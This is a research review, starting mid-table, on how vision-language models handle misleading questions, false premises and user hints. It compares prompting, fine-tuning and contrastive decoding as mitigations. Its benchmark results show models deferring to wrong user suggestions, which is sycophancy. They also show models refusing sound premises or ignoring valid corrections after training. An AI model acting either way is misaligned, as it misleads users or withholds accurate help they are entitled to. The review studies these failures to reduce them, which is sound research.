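|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-vision | 28.1 → 51.5 | 25.3 → 50.5 | 31.9 → 53.5 | 46.0 → 66.0 | 20.8 → 37.5 | 59.4 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7b | 46.5 → 60.6 | 46.7 → 62.3 | 46.4 → 61.8 | 56.3 → 48.0 | 29.2 → 47.8 | 40.6 → 44.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 49.7 → 68.2 | 49.6 → 71.3 | 54.8 → 74.1 | 36.0 → 38.0 | 29.2 → 37.5 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
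| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 18.7 → 82.3 | 18.0 → 85.9 | 20.0 → 86.6 | 22.0 → 68.6 | 12.5 → 62.5 | 31.3 → 16.7 |
| GPT-4V | 82.8 → 92.2 | 83.2 → 93.9 | 89.3 → 99.1 | 88.2 → 90.2 | 70.8 → 75.0 | 51.6 → 41.4 |

Every model improved overall, and the gains on absent objects are much too large to be noise, but GPT-4V's gain on attributes is just one more correct answer.

Counting got worse for four of the five models, although the paragraph added to the prompt tells the model to verify quantities. The percentages after the change fit totals of 28 to 31 scored replies instead of 32, so Qian and colleagues seem to have left some out, and they don't say why. DeepSeek-VL, the only model whose counting score rose, appears to have given 13 correct replies both times, out of 32 before the change and 29 after. Across all five models, correct counting replies fell from 80 to 59, and the total would still have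 fallen if every omitted reply had been correct. The researchers don't explain the drop.

### What a model that disputes everything would score

Every premise in MAD-Bench is false. A model that always replied that the object asked about was not in the image would be right about at least the 778 absent objects, and so would score higher than every open model tested without the paragraph. This is a practical concern because the best open model on MAD-Bench is from the Qwen-VL family, and a model from that family answered "no" to more than 90% of the leading questions in POPE's adversarial setting.

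The counting results are some evidence against the explanation that the prompt merely makes models object more often. The number in a counting question is always too high, so more frequent objections should have raised those scores too. But the prompt could make a model more willing to say that an object is absent without making it more willing to dispute a number. Testing for that would require questions with true premises.

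Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. He tested the text-only model Llama-3.1-8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones, with and without an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The model explicitly contested none of the false premises without the instruction and 74 per cent with it, but with the instruction it also contested 57 per cent of the sound questions.

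Under MAD-Bench's scoring method, that is a gain of 74 points. If leaving a sound question uncontested also counts as a success, the average over the two groups rises only from 50 to 58.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B contested 76 per cent of the false premises and 78 per cent of the sound questions, so its average on the same measure fell slightly. At the forum's natural rate of false premises, about seven in ten of Llama's objections would be mistaken.

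Many of the objections to false premises were also poor. An automatic check against reference corrections confirmed only 53 per cent of Llama's explicit objections, though Wagner notes that the check misses some valid paraphrases. A judge that cannot see the image would have trouble catching similar errors on MAD-Bench.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found the same trade-off across four text benchmarks. Methods that improved answers to questions with false presuppositions consistently reduced accuracy on questions with true ones. The paper attributes this drop to the fact-checking step, which often rejected presuppositions it could not verify. Checking a premise against an image may be easier than checking it against memory, so these rates may not hold on MAD-Bench.

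In a closer multimodal test, *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) paired 356 multiple-choice questions with both their proper images and unrelated ones. A model scored on a question only if it answered correctly with the proper image and declined to answer with the unrelated one, so a model that always objected would score nothing. The added instruction told the model to choose a particular option if the image was irrelevant to the question.

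With that instruction, LLaVA-NeXT-13B's score rose from 29.8 to 54.2 per cent and the 34-billion-parameter version's from 53.4 to 72.5. GPT-4V's fell from 62.4 to 57.9, although it had gained 9 points on MAD-Bench with that benchmark's added paragraph. Most models became less accurate on the ordinary questions because they began to treat sound questions as unanswerable. So a prompt can bring a real improvement even under stricter scoring. LLaVA-NeXT-13B also gained on MAD-Bench, and its improvement here makes it less likely that the whole of that gain came from objecting indiscriminately. But an unrelated image is a much more obvious mismatch than one missing object, and Miyai and colleagues told the model exactly what to reply.

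The starting rate of mistaken objections matters too, because it sets how much harm a prompt could add. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, tested models on a larger benchmark with both true and false premises. They report the share of a model's objections that are right (P), the share of its acceptances that are right (Q), and a "coverage" score that behaves like overall accuracy (A). The share of questions that the model disputes is then

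$$s = \frac{A - Q}{P - Q}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, A = 75.9, P = 84.0 and Q = 70.9 per cent, which gives an s of about 38 per cent. This means the model disputed about 64 per cent of the false premises and 12 per cent of the true ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B disputed about 50 and 19 per cent. Both models could already tell true premises from false ones to some extent, so a prompt might help by making them act on the difference. The benchmark's results include no test of such a prompt.

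### Why the same paragraph did worse on leading questions

Naming the conflict between question and image may not be why this prompt succeeds where generic ones fail. Qian and colleagues tried no other prompt on MAD-Bench, so a plain instruction to think step by step might have produced much of the gain. Zhao and colleagues compared a generic prompt with a paragraph that names the conflict, using the same questions. The generic prompt raised accuracy slightly more often, so naming the conflict was not enough to make a prompt work.

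The form of the questions probably explains part of the difference. A leading question still asks directly whether the object is there, so an instruction to check adds little. "What colour is the cat?" doesn't ask whether there is a cat, so the paragraph adds a check that the question lacks. The benchmarks also differ in their balance of correct answers. Half of the objects in leading POPE are present, so a general shift towards denial, such as CogVLM2 showed with the paragraph, loses as many points there as it gains. On MAD-Bench, the same shift would have looked like resistance to deception.

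The two experiments also used different models. Only the LLaVA-NeXT family appears in both, and its 13-billion-parameter version gained 18.6 points on MAD-Bench, while its 34-billion-parameter version lost 4 points on adversarial POPE. The scoring differed too, since MAD-Bench's judge accepted an objection in any wording, whereas POPE requires a "yes" or a "no".

The paragraph was the same in both experiments, so its content cannot explain the difference between them. The form of the questions, the models and the scoring all changed together, and the published scores are not enough to separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues did not report scores for the paragraph on the false-presupposition version of MM-Vet. Those scores would have shown how the same five models responded to the same prompt when the question presupposed its false claim.

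MAD-Bench also does not show whether a gain on neutral questions carries over to misleading ones. Qian and colleagues designed the paragraph for deceptive questions and do not report accuracy on neutral ones, with or without it. Their result is good evidence that a prompt can make models dispute false premises more often, but not that methods tuned on neutral questions can do the same. The mixed results on leading POPE suggest that even a prompt written for one kind of misleading question may not work on another.

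### Reasoning without an instruction to check

Qian and colleagues scored only models from 2024 or earlier. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 258 MSCOCO images, with questions about absent objects that are easy to confuse with something in the picture. For example, one image shows a newspaper, and the questions are about a magazine. The neutral version asks whether the magazine is in the image, while the misleading version asks where it is, for instance in the upper or lower half. A control asks the same sort of question about a randomly chosen absent object, which is closer to most of MAD-Bench.

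Without step-by-step reasoning, the ten models averaged 72.8 per cent on the control, 77.8 per cent on neutral questions about confusable objects and 43.5 per cent on misleading ones. So false presuppositions were still a serious problem for models from 2025 and 2026, at least when something in the image resembled the absent object.

For five of the models, the researchers compared ordinary answers with answers in a reasoning mode, where the model first writes out a chain of thought. This is the closest thing to a test of a generic step-by-step prompt on false presuppositions. The table shows accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

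| Model | Confusable object, neutral question | Confusable object, false presupposition | Random absent object, false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.8 → 78.3 | 74.8 → 36.8 | 93.8 → 63.2 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 82.6 → 83.0 | 68.6 → 52.3 | 83.0 → 77.1 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | 79.5 → 77.9 | 45.0 → 27.1 | 76.7 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 → 83.0 | 58.1 → 44.2 | 88.4 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.6 → 84.1 | 58.1 → 40.3 | 81.4 → 87.2 |
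| Average | 79.3 → 81.2 | 60.9 → 40.2 | 84.7 → 74.4 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on neutral questions by about 2 points on average and lowered it by about 21 points on questions with false presuppositions about the same objects. The contrast is clearest for Qwen3-VL-32B, which gained 9 points on neutral questions and lost 14 on misleading ones. A developer who tested only neutral questions would have concluded that reasoning made this model hallucinate less.

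One published chain of thought suggests why an explicit instruction to correct the question might matter. Asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus worked out that there was no licence plate. It then reasoned that it had to answer anyway, considered which nearby sign the user might mean, and chose a side. Qian and colleagues' paragraph ends with an instruction to clarify or correct inconsistencies, which addresses the decision to answer anyway. Wang, Cui and colleagues did not test such an instruction, so it is unknown whether one would undo the damage.

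The comparison provides limited evidence about mitigations. Developers did not build the reasoning modes to reduce hallucination, and the two Qwen3-VL models used separately trained variants for reasoning, so the chain of thought was not the only difference. Many of the misleading questions also offer two positions, which pushes a model to pick one more strongly than an open question would. The benchmark has no location questions about objects that are present, so, like MAD-Bench, it cannot distinguish a model that recognises false premises from one that rejects every question of that form.

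## Fine-tuning on ordinary negative questions and fine-tuning on misleading ones

What a model learns from fine-tuning depends heavily on the wording of the training questions. Some training sets meant to reduce hallucination use ordinary questions whose correct answer is often "no", while others use questions that contain a false cue or premise.

### What a single training example rewards

Take the photograph of the dog on the park bench again. An ordinary negative example pairs "Is there a cat in the image?" with the answer "No". A misleading example adds "It looks like there is one" to the question and keeps the same answer. For each example, training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss:

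$$L = -\ln p(\text{correct answer})$$

Each training example pushes up the score of the correct word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, so examples that the model already gets right have little effect. In the invented figures used earlier, the leading cue added 1.5 to the score of "yes" and cut the probability of "no", the correct word, from 0.69 to 0.33. The misleading example therefore has a loss of 1.10, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary one, and pushes up the score of "no" about twice as strongly.

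The ordinary example contains no cue, so training on it can reduce the loss without changing the cue's effect of 1.5. It may still help with misleading questions by strengthening the visual evidence. If it raised the score of "no" from 2.0 to 3.0 under both wordings, "no" would still score higher than "yes", which reaches only 2.7 with the cue. Whether a gain on neutral questions carries over to misleading ones depends on how much the visual evidence grows compared with the cue's effect.

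Training on the misleading example can also reduce the loss by shrinking the cue's effect, and if every cue in the training set is false, the model is never rewarded for using one. Suppose the model misses a ball half hidden behind the bench, scoring "no" at 1.6 and "yes" at 1.0. A user who correctly says that there is a ball would raise "yes" to 2.5, which would correct the mistake. If training has cut the cue's effect to 0.1, "yes" reaches only 1.1 and the mistake remains. Researchers call this stubbornness. Including both true and false cues in the training set discourages it, because a model that ignores every cue gets the answer wrong when a true cue would have corrected it.

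### Ordinary negatives on leading questions

LRV-Instruction, a training set from 2023, is the best-known attempt to reduce hallucination with negative instructions. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from object labels and bounding boxes in Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images. The negative samples concern absent objects or altered facts, so some come close to having false presuppositions.

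LLaVA-RLHF, an open model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, is an example of preference tuning. If the questions used to collect people's preferences are neutral, there is no direct reason to expect such training to weaken the effect of a false cue.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Clearly, Answering Incorrectly*, tested both kinds of fine-tuning on leading questions. For their benchmark, MMR (MultiModal Robustness), they wrote 300 pairs of questions by hand in 12 categories, from text and colour to activities and specialist knowledge. Each pair has a positive question, which tests whether the model understands something in the image, and a leading question meant to mislead it about the same content, for example by altering a number or confusing a property. Every question has four options, which include short explanations to make guessing harder.

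Let B be the number of pairs in which the model gets both questions right, F the number in which it gets only the positive one right, and N the total. The two main measures are

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{F}{B+F}, \qquad \text{robustness accuracy} = \frac{B}{N}$$

Accuracy on positive questions equals the robustness accuracy divided by one minus the misleading rate, and the counts below are calculated using this formula. Liu and colleagues list 25 per cent robustness accuracy and a 50 per cent misleading rate for random guessing, but with two questions of four options each, guessing would give about 6 per cent robustness accuracy and a 75 per cent misleading rate.

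They fine-tuned the same small model, with a 2.7-billion-parameter language part, separately on each training set. LLaVA and SVIT in the table are general instruction sets of mainly positive questions. The large mix adds several standard question-answering sets and some text-only data to the LLaVA set. POPE scores are F1 averaged over the three settings.

| Training data | Samples | POPE F1 | Positive question right (of 300) | Both questions right (of 300) | Misleading rate (%) |
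|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 158,000 | 74.8 | 210 | 89 | 57.6 |
| SVIT | 158,000 | 75.3 | 205 | 101 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA and SVIT | 316,000 | 78.9 | 223 | 96 | 57.0 |
| LRV-Instruction | 340,000 | 79.7 | 219 | 90 | 58.9 |
| MMR training data | 48,000 | 79.6 | 220 | 130 | 40.9 |
| Large mix with LLaVA | 695,000 | 86.5 | 228 | 166 | 27.2 |
| Large mix with MMR data in place of LLaVA | 649,000 | 85.1 | 222 | 171 | 23.0 |

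Fine-tuning on LRV-Instruction instead of the LLaVA set raised F1 on POPE by 4.8 points. The model also answered nine more positive questions correctly, but it got both answers right on only one more pair. Liu and colleagues conclude that most existing training data, including the little that has negative samples, does not improve robustness enough. This comparison supports that conclusion for LRV-Instruction.

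However, the 4.8-point gain on POPE can't safely be credited to negative instructions, because changing the amount of ordinary data can move the score by nearly 8 points. In another experiment, training the model on just 24,000 of the LLaVA samples gave an F1 of 82.5, higher than with either the full LLaVA set or LRV-Instruction. The comparison between LRV-Instruction and the MMR training data is more informative. The two gave almost the same F1 on POPE, but their misleading rates differ by 18 points, so a developer who looked only at POPE would have missed the difference.

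Qian and colleagues claim in the abstract of their MAD-Bench paper that robustly tuned models also fail on false presuppositions. Supporting this claim requires comparing the same model with and without the robust tuning. Low scores alone are not enough, because nearly all the open models they tested scored low without the added prompt. Liu and colleagues make that comparison for LRV-Instruction, though on a different kind of question.

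There is no such comparison for preference tuning. LLaVA-RLHF had the highest misleading rate of the 18 models in the main MMR results, 57.0 per cent, and got both questions right in 92 pairs. Its results were about as bad as those of the small model trained on LLaVA data. But the results do not include the model LLaVA-RLHF was built from, so the preference tuning may have helped a little, done nothing or made things worse.

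### Pairs of positive and negative questions

To make the MMR training data, GPT-4V first extracted details from each image, such as text, objects, attributes and relationships. It then used these details to write positive questions and negative ones that directly contradict them. For the dog on the bench, the positive question might be what the dog is sitting on, and the negative question what the cat is sitting on, with the answer that the animal is a dog. A model can't get both questions right by always accepting the premise or always objecting to it.

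Liu and colleagues tested whether this balance matters. The misleading rate was 63.7 per cent after training only on the positive questions, 56.2 per cent after training only on the negative ones, and 40.9 per cent after training on both. The model trained only on negatives also did very badly on POPE, with an F1 of 54.5, probably because it had learned to deny objects that were there. Adding unpaired negatives to 24,000 LLaVA samples helped a little, lowering the misleading rate from 59.4 to 55.5 per cent and raising F1 on POPE from 82.5 to 84.7. The form of the training samples mattered too. When the researchers merged the positive and negative conversations about an image into one sample, the misleading rate rose back to 63.3 per cent, which is hard to explain by the content of the questions.

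The MMR data has some advantages in this comparison. The same team designed the training data and the benchmark, and built both around contradictory pairs. Sample counts also understate the relative size of the MMR data, because each MMR sample contains nearly seven exchanges on average and each LRV-Instruction sample only one. The two sets contain almost the same number of exchanges.

The large mix of ordinary training questions did more against leading questions than the narrower MMR set written for that purpose. Without any MMR data, the mix cut the misleading rate to 27.2 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for the MMR data alone. Replacing the mix's LLaVA portion with 112,000 MMR samples lowered the rate by only another 4 points and reduced F1 on POPE by 1.4. With two larger language models, the same replacement cut the misleading rate by about 5 points and slightly raised F1.

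Practice with short answers and multiple choice may explain part of this gain, but probably not most of it. The positive questions have the same format, yet the large mix raised the number of them answered correctly by only 18, while the number of pairs with both answers right rose by 77. Broad ordinary training did carry over to misleading questions here, although the mix was not designed to reduce hallucination.

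### Training on false hints

Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, trained models on questions that contain false hints. They first asked twelve open models questions from nine benchmarks, then repeated the questions with an added sentence such as "The true answer is" followed by an option. The models overturned 65 per cent of their correct answers when the option was wrong, and corrected 83 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. They evidently often followed the hint whether it was true or false.

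The researchers selected about 2,500 questions on which the false hint had misled at least six of the models. The questions come from six of these benchmarks and make up the Multimodal Uncertainty Benchmark (MUB), which has 1,700 multiple-choice and 800 true-or-false questions. Low difficulty means that the hint misled six models, medium means nine and high means all twelve. The questions range from counting and colour to chemistry and geography, so MUB tests more than object and attribute hallucination.

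MUB uses explicit hints, which name an answer without giving a reason, and implicit hints, written by GPT-4o, which point towards an answer without stating it. For example, one implicit hint was that blue buses are rare in urban areas, which was meant to make the model think the bus in a picture wasn't blue. The researchers fine-tuned each of the twelve open models on 1,000 examples with explicit hints and 1,000 with implicit ones. All the questions had misled many models, and none came from MUB.

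The table averages those twelve models' individual results, in percent. The middle column is the share of correct answers that became wrong after a false hint, and the last column is the share of wrong answers that became right after a true one. Each arrow points from the value before training to the value after it.

| Hint and difficulty | Correct answers lost to a false hint | Wrong answers corrected by a true hint |
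|---|---|---|
| Explicit, low | 48 → 5 | 67 → 10 |
| Explicit, medium | 71 → 9 | 78 → 8 |
| Explicit, high | 91 → 7 | 93 → 12 |
| Implicit, low | 76 → 25 | 80 → 62 |
| Implicit, medium | 83 → 38 | 82 → 61 |
| Implicit, high | 88 → 38 | 85 → 59 |

The drop in the middle column is far larger than any that prompting achieved. When Dang and colleagues only warned untrained models that a question might contain misleading information, explicit hints still overturned about 69 per cent of correct answers. Training worked best on perception questions, the type closest to object and attribute hallucination. After training, explicit hints overturned about 5 per cent of correct answers on these questions, and implicit hints about 27 per cent. For questions that need specialist knowledge, the figures were 17 and 57 per cent.

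Some of this improvement may be due to steadier answers in general. The researchers asked four of the models each question 20 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. On questions that easily misled the models, that answer's share rose from 65 to 91 per cent after training. Fewer answers would therefore have changed by chance after a hint, even if the models had learned nothing about hints.

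Accuracy without hints also rose, by about 5 points on average on MUB. It did not rise for every model. DeepSeek-VL's accuracy on the high-difficulty questions with explicit hints fell from 62.8 to 60.4 per cent, which the paper reports as a rise. On MMStar and AI2D, two benchmarks not used in training, the average rose by between 1 and 2 points. Training on misleading questions therefore did not harm performance on neutral ones here. But some of the gains seem to come from practice with the format. LLaVA-NeXT-7B went from 49.6 to 69.9 per cent on the low-difficulty questions, and 2,000 examples are unlikely to have improved its visual perception that much.

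After training, the models accepted roughly one true explicit hint in ten (last column of the table), hardly more than the share of false ones. They had learned to ignore such hints rather than judge them. Dang and colleagues count the low acceptance of true hints as a further sign of robustness. That is defensible when the hint only states that the answer is B, because this gives the model no reason to change its answer. But it is a drawback when a user is trying to correct a mistake.

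The trained models were more discriminating with implicit hints. About 60 per cent of the helpful hints still corrected them, but they followed only 25 to 38 per cent of the misleading ones. A model can check a hint that gives a reason against the image or information it already has, which may be why training reduced the effect of these hints less. However, some implicit hints gave away the answer. When the researchers masked those answers for nine models before training, the share of wrong answers that helpful hints corrected fell from 84 to 64 per cent on the high-difficulty questions.

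### Teaching a model to accept some corrections

In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) treated stubbornness as a separate problem. They compared plain fine-tuning on misleading questions with Sycophantic Reflective Tuning. A model trained with the second method describes the image, considers whether the user's suggestion is misleading or corrective, and then answers.

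The reason for describing the image first comes from an experiment without any training. The researchers replaced images with written descriptions that contained the information needed for the answer, and added users' opinions to the questions. Opinions changed 8.7 per cent of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers with images and 2.1 per cent with descriptions. For a LLaVA-NeXT model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 15.6 and 5.0 per cent. Reducing image resolution also made most of the tested models change their answers more often. These results support the view that better use of the image would reduce deference, at least in part. However, replacing the images with descriptions also made the questions easier, because the descriptions contained the answers.

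For the reflective training, Pi and colleagues took about 30,000 questions from eight existing datasets, about two thirds on everyday photographs and the rest on documents, charts, geometry and similar material. GPT-4o-mini wrote misleading and corrective opinions, along with the description and reasoning the model should produce. The data for plain fine-tuning contained misleading suggestions and correct answers, but no corrective opinions, such as a user correctly pointing out the ball in the earlier example.

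The tests used 11 parts of MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, with a maximum total score of 2,200. One version of each question was neutral. Another added "I think the answer is [wrong answer], but I'm really not sure". Other versions supported the right answer, rejected the right or wrong answer, or challenged the model after it had replied. The sycophancy rate is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after an incorrect opinion. The correction rate is the share of originally wrong answers that became right after a correct opinion.

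| Model and training | Neutral score | Score with a wrong suggestion | Sycophancy rate (%) | Correction rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 1846.5 | 1260.6 | 13.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, plain fine-tuning | 1753.7 | 1746.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, reflective tuning | 1827.4 | 1879.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 1442.2 | 951.8 | 19.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain fine-tuning | 1320.1 | 1319.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
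| LLaVA-1.5-7B, reflective tuning | 1405.8 | 1413.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

Plain fine-tuning almost abolished sycophancy, but it also made both models nearly impossible to correct. It lowered Qwen2-VL's neutral score by 5 per cent and LLaVA's by 8 per cent. Each fine-tuned model's score stayed close to its neutral one whatever opinion the researchers added, so the models seem to have stopped using opinions altogether. More training data did little to change that. Qwen2-VL's correction rate fell to 2.6 per cent with 8,000 examples and was only 6.2 per cent with the full set.

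Reflective tuning recovered all of the score that Qwen2-VL had lost to the wrong suggestion and about 94 per cent of what LLaVA had lost. The two models' neutral scores fell by only 1 and 3 per cent. After tuning, Qwen2-VL scored higher with a wrong suggestion than without one, perhaps because an opinion in the question made it process the image more thoroughly.

It is less certain whether the models became better at telling good advice from bad. The difference between the correction rate and the sycophancy rate is a rough measure of this ability. For Qwen2-VL, it was 21 points originally, 6 after plain fine-tuning and 25 after reflective tuning. For LLaVA, the corresponding figures were 22, 2 and 19. By this measure, plain fine-tuning removed most of the ability, while reflective tuning mostly preserved it.

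Unlike the other training data, the reflective data includes both corrective opinions and written reflection. A further test suggests that the reflection contributes to the higher correction rate. When Pi and colleagues removed the reflection step from Qwen2-VL's training but kept the description and conclusion, the correction rate dropped from 28.9 to 10.2 per cent. The sycophancy rate also fell, from 3.5 to 1.6 per cent.

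Prompting Qwen2-VL to follow the same steps without the training raised its sycophancy rate from 13.0 to 35.1 per cent. Its correction rate also rose, to 60.0 per cent, so the model had become more willing to change both right and wrong answers. This fits the suspicion that Volcano's self-revision failed on leading questions partly because the models had never learned the procedure. Reflection also slows the model down. Processing 1,200 items took 2 minutes 9 seconds without the written reasoning and 7 minutes 39 seconds with it.

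### Training on false premises

Training against false presuppositions has to reward a model for disputing the premise, so the danger is over-rejection rather than stubbornness.

Wang, Bingham and colleagues built *HaloQuest*, which has 7,140 training questions and 608 test questions. About 38 per cent of the training questions have false premises, such as whether a man's earrings are gold or silver when he isn't wearing any. Another 42 per cent are visually challenging, most of which can be answered from the image, and the remaining 21 per cent lack the context needed for an answer. The images include photographs and computer-generated pictures, many of them deliberately strange. People and language models wrote the questions, and reviewers rejected or revised those that seemed too easy. The models give free-form answers, which Gemini compares with the reference answers.

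Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on HaloQuest significantly reduced hallucination and preserved performance on standard question-answering tasks. The mixture of training questions suits this goal, because a model that rejected every premise would fail on most of the visually challenging ones. The test set is less balanced than the training set. Half of its questions have false premises, so a model that always replied that the thing asked about was absent could score about 50 per cent, while every open model they tested scored below 36 per cent without the fine-tuning. A higher overall score is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless accuracy on the visually challenging questions is also maintained.

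The training in *Judge Before Answer* can be used to check over-rejection more precisely. Li and colleagues generated questions automatically from Visual Genome images. Each question states a true or false premise and asks about something else in the picture. The false premises cover 13 types, including absent objects, wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations and contradictions of common sense. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on worked answers that point out the error, then with reinforcement learning. The model was rewarded for the reply's format, the answer's correctness and the quality of its reasoning, which another language model judged.

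Training raised overall accuracy on the test from 75.9 to 79.5 per cent. Afterwards, 86.2 per cent of the model's objections and 74.9 per cent of its acceptances were right. The model disputed about 70 per cent of the false premises, by the formula given earlier, up from 64. It disputed about 11 per cent of the true ones, down from 12, so there was no sign of over-rejection.

The improvement is small for such elaborate training. The margins of error printed with the scores appear to be fractions, so they would be 3 to 5 percentage points, about as large as the gains. The model improved by similar amounts on perceptual questions (77.7 to 81.1 per cent) and on questions about relations and scenes (71.2 to 75.5). Li and colleagues tested the model only on their own data, so the results do not show whether it also became more accurate on neutral questions or on false premises written by others.

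### From one form of misleading question to another

Dang and colleagues tested whether resistance to one kind of hint carries over to another by training models on 1,000 questions with only explicit hints, then testing them on MUB with implicit ones. Two rows of the results repeat the same figures and may contain copying mistakes. For the other ten models, the average share of correct answers lost to implicit hints fell from 75 to 59 per cent at low difficulty, from 82 to 69 at medium and from 88 to 67 at high. Some resistance carried over, but much less than the models gained from training that included implicit hints.

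The results also varied greatly between models. For MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5, the share at low difficulty fell from 70 to 27 per cent. For the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, it fell only from 87 to 85 per cent, although mixed training had brought it down to 24 per cent. From similar examples, some models seem to have learned a general caution about added claims, while others learned little more than how to ignore a stock phrase.

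Resistance to false hints carried over well to new questions in the same form, but so did a tendency to reject true ones. The researchers trained models on 500 explicit and 500 implicit examples, then tested them with explicit hints on SEED-Bench, another multiple-choice benchmark, which supplied none of the training examples. The share of correct answers lost to false hints fell from about 50 to 7 per cent. Acceptance of true hints also fell, from about 79 to 16 per cent.

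Changing the form of the answer made much more difference. When models answered 200 questions from MUB in their own words, false explicit hints overturned about 92 per cent of correct answers before training and about 65 per cent after it. For implicit hints, the share fell from about 92 to 58 per cent. Many of these percentages are based on very few answers, because the models got few of the open questions right to begin with. Even so, a model that loses 5 to 9 per cent of its correct answers to explicit hints in multiple choice can evidently lose most of them in ordinary conversation.

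Dang and colleagues and Pi and colleagues measured resistance to added hints and opinions, so it is still unknown how hint-trained models would respond to false presuppositions. Plain fine-tuning seems unlikely to help much. A model that has learned to ignore "The true answer is yes" still has a complete question to answer, but if it ignores the false assumption that there is a cat in "What colour is the cat?", no question is left. Reflective tuning might do better because it trains the model to compare the user's words with a description of the image, but the model has only practised this on opinions added to otherwise sound questions.

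## Decoding that contrasts a clear image with a degraded one

Decoding methods need no training data, so nobody has to decide how to word the training questions. The best-known one for images is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). VCD contrasts the model's scores for the original image with its scores for a noisy copy. The question is the same for both images, so a false cue in it affects both sets of scores.

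### How visual contrastive decoding works

VCD chooses each word of the answer in four steps:

1. The model processes the question with the clear image, which gives every word w a logit z_w.
2. The model processes the same question with a copy of the image covered in random noise, which gives every word a second logit, z′_w.
3. VCD drops every word whose probability with the clear image is less than a fraction β of the most probable word's. The usual value of β is 0.1.
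4. VCD combines the two logits of each remaining word and chooses a word from the resulting scores:

$$\text{score}(w) = (1+a)\,z_w - a\,z'_w = z_w + a\,(z_w - z'_w)$$

The number a sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1. A word's score rises if the clear image supports the word more than the noisy one does, and falls if the noisy image supports it more.

The cut-off in the third step is called the adaptive plausibility constraint. Without it, the subtraction could promote an absurd word just because the noisy image made it even less likely. On a yes-or-no question, if the clear image makes "yes" more than ten times as probable as "no" (a logit difference of about 2.3), the constraint removes "no" before the subtraction, so VCD can't change the answer.

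*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that, once noise has destroyed the visual detail, a model relies mostly on its expectations about which objects occur together. A noisy picture of a table should therefore still lead the model to predict a chair, and subtracting its predictions for the noisy image from those for the clear one should remove that guess.

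### OPERA and methods that change attention

*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) describes several other decoding methods that work on attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input and the text so far contributes to the next word. OPERA keeps several candidate answers going at once, and when it finds a pattern of attention that signals relying too heavily on certain earlier words, it goes back and chooses different words. PAI increases the attention on the image and subtracts the scores that the model gives without any image. AttnReal moves attention that has built up on earlier words back to the image.

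These methods should respond differently to a leading cue. OPERA has hardly any earlier words to revise when the answer is just "yes" or "no". PAI might weaken the cue directly, because attention weights add up to one and a larger share for the image leaves less for the question. AttnReal would not do so if it takes attention only from words of the answer. These predictions are inferred from how the methods work, not from tests.

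Wu and colleagues also found that some models hallucinated more when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations to increase reliance on the image. PAI reduced hallucination in descriptions by Shikra, an open model from 2023, but Shikra also mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's images (33.5 per cent, down from 51.4). These results count against the simplest version of the view that better use of the image would cure both ordinary hallucination and deference to the user.

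Cost matters too. In timings from *CRoPS* (2026), plain sampling took 215 seconds, VCD 550 and OPERA 1,947.

### What a leading cue does to the scores

The answer to a yes-or-no question depends only on the margin, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". A positive margin means "yes". Let g be the margin for a neutral question with the clear image, and let g′ be the margin for the same question with the noisy image. VCD's margin on that question is g + a(g − g′).

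Now suppose that a leading cue adds c to the margin in both runs. VCD's margin becomes

$$(1+a)(g+c) - a(g'+c) = g + a(g-g') + c$$

The first run adds the cue with weight 1 + a and the subtraction removes it with weight a, leaving a weight of 1. The cue has the same weight without VCD, where the margin is g + c. Any protection against the cue therefore has to come from a(g − g′), the extra weight given to the image.

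Let g = −1 for the photograph of the dog without a cat, so the model correctly answers that there is no cat. Suppose the noisy copy makes a cat seem slightly likely, with g′ = 0.5, and let a = 1.

| Cue suggesting a cat | Margin without VCD | Margin with VCD |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 ("no") | −2.5 ("no") |
| c = 1.5 | 0.5 ("yes") | −1.0 ("no") |
| c = 3 | 2.0 ("yes") | 0.5 ("yes") |

The weaker cue flips the ordinary answer but not VCD's, while the stronger cue flips both. VCD raises the cue strength needed to mislead the model from 1 to 2.5, but a given cue still moves the margin by the same amount in both columns. If a cue in this example were stronger than 3.3, "yes" would be more than ten times as probable as "no" with the clear image, and VCD's cut-off would remove "no", the correct answer, whatever the noisy copy showed.

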